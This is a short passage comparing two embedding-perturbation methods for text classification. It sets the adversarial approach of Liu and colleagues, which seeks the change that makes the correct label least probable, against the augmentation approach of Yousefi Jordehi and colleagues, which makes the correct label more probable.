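Both methods change embeddings, but with opposite aims. Liu and colleagues look for the change that makes the correct label least probable, which is the text equivalent of Mądry and colleagues' inner maximisation. Yousefi Jordehi and colleagues make the correct label more probable, so their copies are easier to classify than the originals. This helps keep the label correct, but it is data augmentation and doesn't search for the model's mistakes.
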